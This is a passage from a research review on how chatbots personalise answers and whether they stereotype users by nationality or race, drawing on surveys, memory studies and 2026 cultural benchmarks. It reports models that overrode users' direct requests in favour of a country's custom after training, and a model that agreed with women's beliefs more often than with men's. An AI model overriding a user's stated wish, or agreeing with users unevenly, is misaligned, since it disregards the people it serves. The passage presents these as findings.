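Another weakness is that the researchers report only averages for each group. Black respondents averaged above 6 on both worries, but this does not show that the same people had both. If half a group rated its worry about generic answers at 10 and its worry about stereotypes at 2, and the other half did the reverse, the group would average 6 on both, yet nobody in it would be very worried about both. The first half should turn personalisation on and the second should turn it off. The researchers have each respondent's answers, so they could check how often the two worries occur together.

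In the survey, more than half of every group said they would turn on each of the four kinds of personalisation, and the rates were similar for Black and White respondents. Wang and colleagues interpret these similar rates as hiding unequal experiences. They suggest that privacy, which worried all four groups more than stereotyping did, may have outweighed the other concerns. A worry rated 6 out of 10 may also be too weak to change what most people do.

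A user has more than two options, since she can leave personalisation off and ask for Ethiopian recipes. But if the default already suits White users, she has to do work that they do not. The family doctors in Western Sydney who waited for patients to raise their culture gave those patients the same extra work. This is the most persuasive part of the argument, and it holds even if no stereotyping has occurred.

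The researchers suggest making default answers less Western to spread the burden. That might be fairer, but it could just move the errors to different people, as in the invented surname example.

### What users know and can change

A user can correct a chatbot's assumptions only if she knows what it has stored. At the time of the field study, ChatGPT kept a list of saved memories that users could read and edit. Of the participants who used ChatGPT, 68 per cent did not know this feature existed. Among those who had saved memories, the figure was 55 per cent. Of the Gemini users, 67 per cent did not know it could draw on their search history.

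Asking the chatbot was not an adequate substitute. Participants typed "What is my name?", whose answer they could easily check. The table shows how many people got each reply.

| Account | Right name | Wrong name | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, user had supplied a name | 145 | 9 | 97 |
| ChatGPT, user had not supplied a name | 21 | 15 | 113 |
| Gemini, which probably had the name | 48 | 19 | 333 |

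ChatGPT replied that it did not know the user's name for 39 per cent of the people who had supplied one. It also gave some wrong names, which is arguably worse, because a chatbot with the wrong name for a user may tailor its answers to somebody else's background. Kantharuban and colleagues had already found that models give unreliable answers about their own use of race.

Participants seemed to turn against personalisation during the study. After looking at the memory feature, 91 per cent of ChatGPT users said they would use it, but by the end only 26 per cent wanted to keep personalisation on. For Gemini the figure fell from 92 to 27 per cent. Wang and colleagues conclude that experience teaches people more than information does. The wording of the questions probably accounts for some of the fall, because the first asked whether people would use the feature and the last asked whether they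 wanted instructions for turning it off. ChatGPT users had also already been promised those instructions.

Users can also control personalisation by giving the chatbot written instructions, but many people found these hard to write. The survey asked all 1,200 respondents what they would tell a chatbot about when to personalise. The most common request, from 22 per cent, was not to personalise answers on work and professional topics, while 9 per cent wanted personalisation only for work. Some instructions were too vague to follow, such as "Personalize where a unique response is required". People's general rules also did not always match the individual questions they had ticked.

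### What developers say about names, location and memory

OpenAI's help page *Memory in ChatGPT* now addresses some of these problems. ChatGPT may use the name on a user's account when relevant if the chat history setting is on. This could explain why a chatbot uses a person's name without being given it in a chat. ChatGPT can also use remembered details, such as location, to tailor web searches.

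ChatGPT may list sources below a personalised answer, showing which past chat, saved memory or email contributed to it. Users can mark a source as irrelevant or start a temporary chat without personalisation. These controls are better than asking the chatbot what it knows. But OpenAI says that the sources may not include every factor behind an answer, and that the memory summary page may leave things out. Choosing "Don't mention this again" makes ChatGPT mention a detail less often but doesn't delete the original.

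The page has no rule on whether ChatGPT may infer a nationality or ethnicity from a name. A list of sources could show a user that her name contributed to an answer about mourning without showing that the model had taken the name as a sign that she was Hindu, which is the assumption she would need to correct.

Under OpenAI's separate rules on what ChatGPT may store, it should not save sensitive details such as race, religion or health unless the user explicitly asks, according to *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers examined 2,050 saved memories from 80 ChatGPT users, mostly in the United States and Europe, who had requested their data and donated it. Only 4 per cent of the memories followed an explicit request to remember something. About 7 per cent contained data that European law treats as especially sensitive, most often about health, and 54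 per cent of the participants had at least one such memory.

ChatGPT's saved memories often contain cues to a user's background. In a study by Dash and colleagues, they included the names of 63 per cent of participants and details of social identity for 57 per cent. These percentages are approximate, because another model did the labelling and agreed with human annotators only 74 per cent of the time. The researchers did not test whether the memories changed any answers.

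Google's Gemini collects location by default, and Wang and colleagues quote a Google help page from the time of their study that describes location data as "always collected". After the researchers removed answers that named only chains, 81 per cent of Gemini's answers to participants' restaurant requests and 59 per cent of ChatGPT's were local. Recommending nearby restaurants is a good use of location, but the field study did not test whether either chatbot also used location to guess a person's values or customs.

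### Changes since the field study

ChatGPT's memory was much more limited in the spring of 2025. According to OpenAI, saved memories, introduced in 2024, depended on strong signals such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". ChatGPT became able to draw on all past chats in April 2025, as the field study was starting, but Search Engine Journal reported that only paying subscribers had this feature at first. Of the 400 ChatGPT participants, 319 were on the free plan, so most participants probably did not have it.

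The version of ChatGPT's memory that OpenAI began to release in June 2026 is more capable and is also meant for free users. According to Windows Report's *OpenAI Upgrades ChatGPT Memory With Smarter Recall and Better Personalization*, recall of facts about the user in OpenAI's own tests rose from 67.9 per cent in 2025 to 82.8 per cent in 2026, and adherence to the user's preferences rose from 55.3 to 71.3 per cent. A chatbot that remembers more has more evidence about the individual, but also more signs of their nationality, religion and ethnicity. The near-absence of racial tailoring in 2025 may therefore not have lasted.

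Later studies of people using chatbots have mostly been about other questions. For *Tailored to you*, researchers at Google DeepMind had 992 people discuss relationships with a chatbot for five days. One version of the chatbot had no information about the person, one remembered the earlier sessions, and one had a description of the person based on a questionnaire. How close people felt to the chatbot, and how competent they thought it was, depended more on repeated use than on personalisation. The study compared ways of personalising and mainly measured people's attitudes and behaviour, so it provides little evidence about stereotyping.

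*When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compares groups of users in conversations with AI companions. When users expressed a belief, GPT-4.1 agreed with women 19 percentage points more often than with men. The analysis was exploratory and some of the groups were small. Women and men may also have expressed different beliefs, so the model could have been responding to what they said rather than to their gender.

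None of these studies tested nationality in real accounts. The field study recruited Black and White Americans through an online research platform, and most were under 45. Its comparisons left out Asian and Hispanic Americans, for whom laboratory studies found some strong effects. The results may also generalise poorly to other countries. A Black user and a White user in Chicago may have the same location and language and similar first names, so a chatbot has little to distinguish them by. A user in Kathmandu who writes in Nepali gives it a location, a language and often a surname that all point to the same nationality.

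## Conversation history and stated preferences as individual cues

A user's earlier conversations could show what she believes better than her location, language or surname. A user in Kathmandu might have mentioned that she makes her own medical decisions, or that she never accepts a treatment until her father approves it. Several studies from 2026 test whether models use such evidence, and whether they follow a wish that goes against a country's customs.

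### Simulated patients who differ within a culture

*CCBENCH* (Varadarajan, Yerukola and colleagues, 2026) tests chatbots for cultural competence, a term borrowed from health care. The researchers simulated 60 people, ten from each of six cultures (Afghan, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepali and Vietnamese). GPT-5.2 wrote 18 past conversations between each person and a chatbot. Three of the 18 were about health or daily life, and the rest began with the opening lines of real chats. The researchers removed statements such as "I am from Nepal" but kept hints such as "Namaste". They then gave models a person's conversations, followed by one of 52 questions from online health forums.

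The people differ because the researchers assigned their values at random. A value counts as +1 if the person holds it and −1 if not. Each custom depends on one or more values, and the average determines the person's attitude to it:

adherence = sum of the person's scores on the custom's values / number of those values

The person follows the custom if the result is above zero and avoids it if the result is below zero. If the result is zero, the person is neutral and the custom is not scored.

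One Nepali custom, for example, is to put the family first in health decisions and perhaps defer to elders or male heads before accepting treatment. It depends on two values, "collectivism and family duty" and "respect for hierarchy and tradition". Someone who holds both has an average of 1 and follows the custom, someone who holds neither has an average of −1 and avoids it, and someone who holds only one is neutral. If each value is as likely to be present as absent, about a quarter of simulated Nepalis will follow the custom, a quarter will avoid it and half will be neutral.

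For each custom that a person follows or avoids, GPT-5.2 wrote a recommendation on how an answer should take it into account, then judged which recommendations each answer met. The table gives the percentage met when the answering model had no information about the person, when it had their past conversations, and when it had an explicit list of the customs they follow and avoid.

| Model | Avoided customs: no information | Avoided: conversations | Avoided: explicit list | Followed customs: no information | Followed: conversations | Followed: explicit list |
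|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 47.3 | 51.7 | 50.9 | 3.5 | 6.5 | 22.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.2 | 45.3 | 39.4 | 2.1 | 4.9 | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 38.2 | 46.0 | 27.7 | 2.3 | 4.4 | 23.7 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 39.7 | 37.9 | 25.5 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 14.5 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 28.6 | 43.7 | 0.9 | 1.4 | 6.2 | 0.9 |

When given the conversations, GPT-5.2 accommodated 51.7 per cent of the customs people avoided but only 6.5 per cent of those they followed. Even with the explicit list, it accommodated only 22.2 per cent of the customs they followed. The figures for Qwen are unreliable because it often reasoned at length without producing an answer when given extra information.

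### How much of the score is the default answer

A chatbot can score points on avoided customs without resisting any stereotype, although Varadarajan and colleagues call this score "stereotype resistance". GPT-5.2 scored 47.3 per cent when it knew nothing about the person. A chatbot that tells everyone to make their own medical decisions, for example, will suit a Nepali user who doesn't defer to her elders.

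The conversations raised GPT-5.2's score by 4.4 percentage points on customs the user avoids and 3.0 points on customs the user follows. The gap between the two scores was 43.8 points without the conversations and 45.2 points with them, so nearly all of it comes from the model's default answer. Varadarajan and colleagues also attribute the gap to a Western default, so "stereotype resistance" is a misleading name for the higher score.

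*Towards Natural Personalization* (2026) tests whether models remember preferences by asking questions that a model would probably get wrong if it ignored the user. For instance, a question that tests a preference for employers that allow unlimited sick days must not mention sick leave. In CCBENCH, followed customs come close to meeting this condition, but avoided customs don't. The rise from 3.5 to 6.5 per cent is therefore a better measure of what GPT-5.2 gained from the conversations than the score of 51.7 per cent.

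The default also helps explain why models did worse for people who followed more customs. At the rates measured when GPT-5.2 was given the conversations, it would accommodate about 4.3 of ten preferences for someone who avoids eight customs and follows two (8 × 0.517 + 2 × 0.065), but only about 1.6 for someone who follows eight and avoids two. Traditional people would therefore get answers that suit them less, even if the model treated them no differently from anyone else.

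An explicit list helped most models with customs the person follows, but DeepSeek-R1 and Llama did worse on customs the person avoids when given the list than when given no information. Perhaps mentioning a custom makes a model more likely to bring it up, even when the person is listed as avoiding it. Varadarajan and colleagues did not test this explanation.

### Customs taken from written profiles

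The customs in CCBENCH come from the health profiles of Mosaica, a database compiled by specialists who interviewed members of each community. A language model condensed the profiles into lists, which the researchers checked by hand. The lists look a lot like hospital handouts. One entry describes a Chinese person who "minimizes or withholds expressions of pain", and Mount Sinai's sheet has a similar description.

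The six lists, for Afghans, Burmese, Chinese, Māori, Nepalis and Vietnamese, all include some form of stoicism about pain, distress or illness. A trait listed for all six groups may describe patients in general. Like the hospital lists, the six lists give no figures for how common stoicism is.

CCBENCH uses its lists more carefully than the handouts did, because it allows for group members who don't fit them. But it still describes each person entirely by which entries they accept, and some of the links between values and customs are strange. The Nepali list connects the belief that injections work better than tablets with a preference for natural or traditional healing, so a simulated Nepali who doesn't share that preference counts as avoiding the belief in injections.

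Some low scores may also reflect good judgement. One Nepali custom is to put off seeking medical help until symptoms are severe, and a responsible answer might well advise against it. The researchers chose questions that GPT-5.2 classed as relevant to more than 90 per cent of the customs, but an answer about a rash would be tiresome if it also covered fasting, family elders and the custom of treating the right hand as clean and the left as polluted. It would also repeat the error, described earlier, of bringing up a trait that fits the person but has nothing to do with the question.

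The scoring is also uncertain. Two people who checked 50 answers agreed with each other 74 per cent of the time, while GPT-5.2, which did the scoring, agreed with one of them 64 per cent of the time and the other 62 per cent. GPT-5.2 was also one of the models tested, so it scored its own answers.

Past conversations can also act as group cues, and Tonneau and colleagues used them that way. A model could recognise a Nepali user from "Namaste" and assume that the user follows Nepali customs. If the models did only this, the conversations should have raised scores for customs that users follow and lowered them for customs that users avoid. Both scores rose for every model except Llama. This is some evidence that the models used what each person had said, although longer answers might also have met more recommendations by chance.

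The improvement was small, and it came from conversations that another model had written. Zhong and colleagues also used model-written dialogues, which made answers less typical of a group but not reliably more accurate.

### Knowing a user's country without using it

A model may draw the right conclusion about a user and then fail to apply it. *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* (Miao, Zhu and Shwartz, 2026) tested this with units of measurement, which are standard within most countries, so giving a French user a temperature in Celsius carries little risk of stereotyping.

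Their test has 3,672 conversations about temperature, distance, speed, room size or price, with users from ten countries. Some conversations contain hints about the user's country, such as a purchase from the French retailer Fnac or a phone number in the French format. The user then asks a question about a picture, such as what temperature it shows. Separately, the researchers asked the models to guess the user's country.

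The best models in each family guessed the country correctly about 80 per cent of the time after one hint and almost always after two. Their choice of units improved much more slowly. Stating the country outright narrowed the gap for every model except Llama 3.2 11B. When the researchers told models to work out the user's background before answering, the best ones chose the right units at least as often as they had guessed the right country, but smaller models still fell short of that.

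The same kind of general instruction to consider culture did much less in CCBENCH, where it raised GPT-5.2's score on followed customs from 6.5 to 10.3 per cent. A model can choose Celsius from one fact about France, but deciding how far to involve a user's father in her treatment takes a judgement about that family, and the instruction doesn't supply the information needed to make it.

It is a nuisance when a chatbot infers that a user wants Celsius but answers in Fahrenheit. The same failure can protect the user when the inference is about religion or family duty, because the chatbot's guess doesn't affect its advice. A developer who fixed the Celsius problem by telling the chatbot to apply everything it infers about a user's background could therefore make stereotyping worse.

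With no hints, the models that guessed a country chose the United States most often. Qwen3-VL-32B did so 94 per cent of the time. But the models mostly answered in metric units, which suggests that a default answer can combine conventions from several places.

### A country's custom against a person's wish

A stated preference should be the clearest individual cue, since the model doesn't have to infer it. *Whose Norms?* (Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea, 2026) tested whether models follow a local custom or allow a stated preference when the two conflict. For example, a guest in India might be expected to wait for the host before eating but prefer to start while the food is hot.

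The researchers took customs from two existing collections covering up to 149 countries, and GPT-4o wrote a conflicting preference for each. Four annotators judged 96 per cent of a sample of these preferences plausible. Each situation involves two people and comes in three versions. In the first, the person acting wants to depart from the custom and the other person favours the custom. In the second, their positions are reversed, and in the third, both want to depart from it. Varying the people's countries, ages and genders produced 318,720 cases.

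The table shows how often each model allowed the preference, first with no special instruction and then with an instruction to balance customs and personal preferences.

| Model | No instruction (%) | Instruction to balance (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 35.8 | 36.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33.1 | 34.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 16.0 | 23.8 |
| Qwen3 4B | 13.6 | 12.6 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 2.1 | 3.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.0 | 0.8 |

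Every model chose the custom in most cases. Mistral almost always did, even when both people preferred something else. The instruction to balance made a noticeable difference only for DeepSeek.

Choosing the custom is not necessarily stereotyping, because the host's country is part of the situation and a guest who wants to avoid giving offence needs to know what people there expect. The reason for the preference also matters. Models were more likely to allow preferences based on identity, health or diet than ones based on habit or convenience, and many people would probably draw a similar distinction.

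The differences between countries are harder to defend. Models allowed preferences more often in Western and Latin American settings than in South Asian or Middle Eastern ones. Llama allowed them most often in Australia, Brazil, New Zealand, Canada and the United States, and chose the custom over the preference most often in Bangladesh, South Sudan, Pakistan, Sri Lanka and Saudi Arabia. Some of these customs may really be stricter, but Borah and colleagues warn that the pattern could come from stereotypes in the training data.

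Models also gave people the least freedom in their own country. They were more likely to allow a visitor to Pakistan to reject a local custom than to allow a Pakistani to do so. This makes some sense, since hosts often excuse foreigners, but it also means that a stated preference counts for less when it comes from a member of the group who differs from its prototype.

Age had a much smaller effect on average, though it could make a striking difference in individual cases. In one Iranian example, a model allowed a younger man to offer something with his left hand because it was more comfortable, but told an older man with the same preference to follow the custom.

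Borah and colleagues also asked 200 people in Brazil, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States what they would do in 63 such situations and what would be socially appropriate. People disagreed most about situations in their own country. GPT-5.4-mini, Llama and Qwen chose the custom more often than the respondents did. All the models were poor at predicting which situations people would disagree about, with a best correlation of 0.24. The researchers do not treat the majority's choice as correct, because a host and a guest can reasonably see the same dinner differently.

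*NORMCRAFT* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) aims to make models' answers reflect customs more often. It took only the statements of custom from *Whose Norms?* and used them to train a model that suggests relevant national norms, which a second model then works into its answers. In the paper's example, a request for sunscreen advice also gets advice on suitable clothing. With these suggestions, the share of answers on one test that reflected at least one expected norm rose from 52.4 to 76.8 per cent. The test measures whether norms appear in an answer, not whether the user wanted them.

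### Requests that go against custom

In *Whose Norms?*, the model weighs two people's preferences against a custom. A direct request from one person to another is simpler. If a host asks a guest to keep their shoes on in a country where guests take them off, the considerate thing is to do as the host asks.

Arif, Danisman and colleagues (2026), in *The Culture Within*, came to such requests after first testing how models respond to false claims about customs, using 9,261 situations in 75 countries. In Indonesia, for instance, people usually don't open a gift as soon as they receive it, but the prompt might claim that they do. When the prompt gave only the country's name, 58 to 75 per cent of the models' written advice matched the documented custom. Adding the false claim cut this to 43 per cent for Qwen 3.5 27B and to 16 to 18 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B.

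The source of the claim made a large difference. In a smaller sample, at most 7.5 per cent of any model's answers were correct when the claim was attributed to "a guide to local customs". When the user added "I am not sure this is right", the figure rose to 43 per cent for Llama, 60 per cent for Gemma and 91 per cent for Qwen. This suggests that a chatbot given a hospital's cultural handout might follow its mistakes closely, and that doubt about a specific claim can affect answers much more than a general caution.

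The researchers then trained the models on examples that corrected false claims. Afterwards, 85 to 93 per cent of answers matched the documented custom despite a false claim. But when someone in the situation had asked for something else, the trained models often still recommended the custom. For 500 such requests, the table gives the percentage of answers that did what the person had asked.

| Model | Before training | After training to correct false claims |
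|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.9 | 25.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.7 | 36.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 84.1 | 21.0 |

The training had taught the models to maintain accurate statements about a country when challenged, and they applied those statements even when information about an individual conflicted with them. The nurse who dismissed a Latina patient's moaning made a similar mistake, although what she had learned may not have been accurate.

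The researchers corrected the problem in Llama by adding examples of genuine requests to its training. It then did what the person asked every time, and in 99 per cent of answers it also mentioned that the usual custom was different. But the added training made Llama more likely to go along with a false claim when the prompt didn't name the country. The share of these answers that matched the documented custom fell from 80.4 to 66.6 per cent. The requests also had a recognisable form and were always genuine, so Llama may be less reliable when users express their wishes less directly.

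Llama 3.1 8B, which appears in both studies, followed about 75 per cent of direct requests here before any extra training, but allowed only 33 per cent of the preferences in *Whose Norms?*. The two tests differ in several ways, for example in that one requires written advice and the other a choice between two options. Still, the comparison suggests that a user who wants to depart from a custom will do better to ask directly than to mention a preference in passing.

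Arif and colleagues also found that models may not follow an accurate description of a custom. When a true custom differed from a model's default and the prompt didn't name the country, models followed it only 61 to 67 per cent of the time for countries outside the English-speaking world. Naming the country raised this to between 88 and 92 per cent. A user who explains how her family does things may therefore also have to state her nationality, which is a group cue, before the chatbot follows her description.

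### A person's own statements compared with demographics

Most users never tell a chatbot their view on the exact question at hand, so a model has to infer it from what they have said about other things. In *Can Language Models Reason about Individualistic Human Values and Preferences?*, Jiang, Sorensen and colleagues (2024) measured how much such statements help. They turned World Values Survey answers into sentences such as "I don't believe in life after death". For each of 800 respondents, they then gave models 50 to 200 of that person's sentences and had them predict the person's answers to other questions.

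GPT-4o was right 54.8 per cent of the time with no information about the person, 60.3 per cent with demographic details alone, 60.6 per cent with 50 of the person's own statements, and 63.5 per cent with 200 statements. Adding demographic details to the statements made no significant difference. Jiang and colleagues conclude that demographics can't substitute for a description of someone's values.

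The result is less favourable to individual cues than that conclusion suggests, because it took about 50 statements to match the accuracy GPT-4o reached with a demographic profile. The table adds other methods and a harder version of the test, where the model chose between more finely graded answers. All figures are percentages of correct predictions.

| Method | Broad answers | Finely graded answers |
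|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 45.4 | 27.9 |
| GPT-4o with no information | 54.8 | 33.1 |
| GPT-4o with demographics | 60.3 | 40.7 |
| GPT-4o with 200 of the person's statements | 63.5 | 35.6 |
| The most common answer worldwide | 65.0 | 48.7 |
| The most common answer among people who made similar statements | 73.7 | 59.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained on other people's answers | 74.7 | 60.6 |

On the finely graded answers, GPT-4o did better when given demographics than when given 200 statements. It also did worse in every condition than a method that always gave the world's most common answer for everyone.

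The last two rows show that the statements contained far more information than GPT-4o used. Predicting the most common answer among people who had made similar statements was right 73.7 per cent of the time, 8.7 points better than using the worldwide answer. A much smaller model trained on other respondents' answers did slightly better. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may make better use of such statements.

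These statements are also indirect. A user's view of life after death, for example, is weak evidence about whether she wants her family to hear a diagnosis first. If she has said "Tell me the facts before my family hears them", the model doesn't need the other 199 statements.

### Asking before assuming

A chatbot can ask users what they prefer, as clinicians do when they ask patients what matters most to them. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) mathematically models the trade-off between better answers and the burden of questions. In the model, the chatbot knows how preferences vary among users in general, while each user knows only their own.

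Knowledge about groups can help a chatbot decide when to ask users about their preferences. If nearly everyone in a country uses Celsius, asking which temperature scale to use wastes the user's time. If people there are divided over whether a widowed mother should live with her children, the chatbot has a good reason to ask for the user's view.

Learning a user's preferences by asking becomes harder when an answer depends on several of them. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025) gave simulated users one to three hidden preferences on subjects such as medical care, personal finance and travel. The assistant could ask one question per turn, and its answer had to fit all the user's preferences. Assistants generally needed more turns and succeeded less often when users had more preferences.

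A single question may not be enough. Suppose that advice about the user's mother depends on three independent things: what the mother wants, what the user can afford and whether the two of them get on. If the chatbot's assumption about each is right 80 per cent of the time (an invented figure), all three will be right only about 51 per cent of the time (0.8³). The table assumes that the user always gives a clear answer.

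| Questions asked | Chance that the advice fits (%) | Gain from the latest question (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 51 | – |
| 1 | 64 | 13 |
| 2 | 80 | 16 |
| 3 | 100 | 20 |

Each question helps more than the one before it, so a chatbot that stops after the first gives up most of the benefit. But three questions are a lot for someone who wants a quick reply, and a conditional answer might serve her better.

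The chatbot also has to avoid guessing about anything it didn't ask about. The system in *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (2026) first asks a limited number of questions and writes a profile from the replies. A second step produces the answer, with instructions to use only the preferences the user stated and "neutral defaults" for everything else. These instructions rule out adding a presumed cultural belief to the profile, but the defaults may still suit some users better than others. Neither the instructions nor the test with hidden preferences shows whether asking reduces cultural stereotyping.

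*FaST* (2025) describes it as unrealistic to expect people to write out the answers they would have preferred, because this is "time-consuming and cognitively demanding". Instead, it gives every user the same short questionnaire and has them pick the response they like best. This is easier, but a user whose view isn't among the options can only choose the nearest one.

Users also give up some privacy. Jiang and colleagues warn that adapting to individual values requires deeply private information, and that people may disclose even more to a chatbot that seems to share their values. A user who explains why she doesn't want her father involved in her treatment might get much better advice, but she also tells a company something about her family that it couldn't have learned from her surname.
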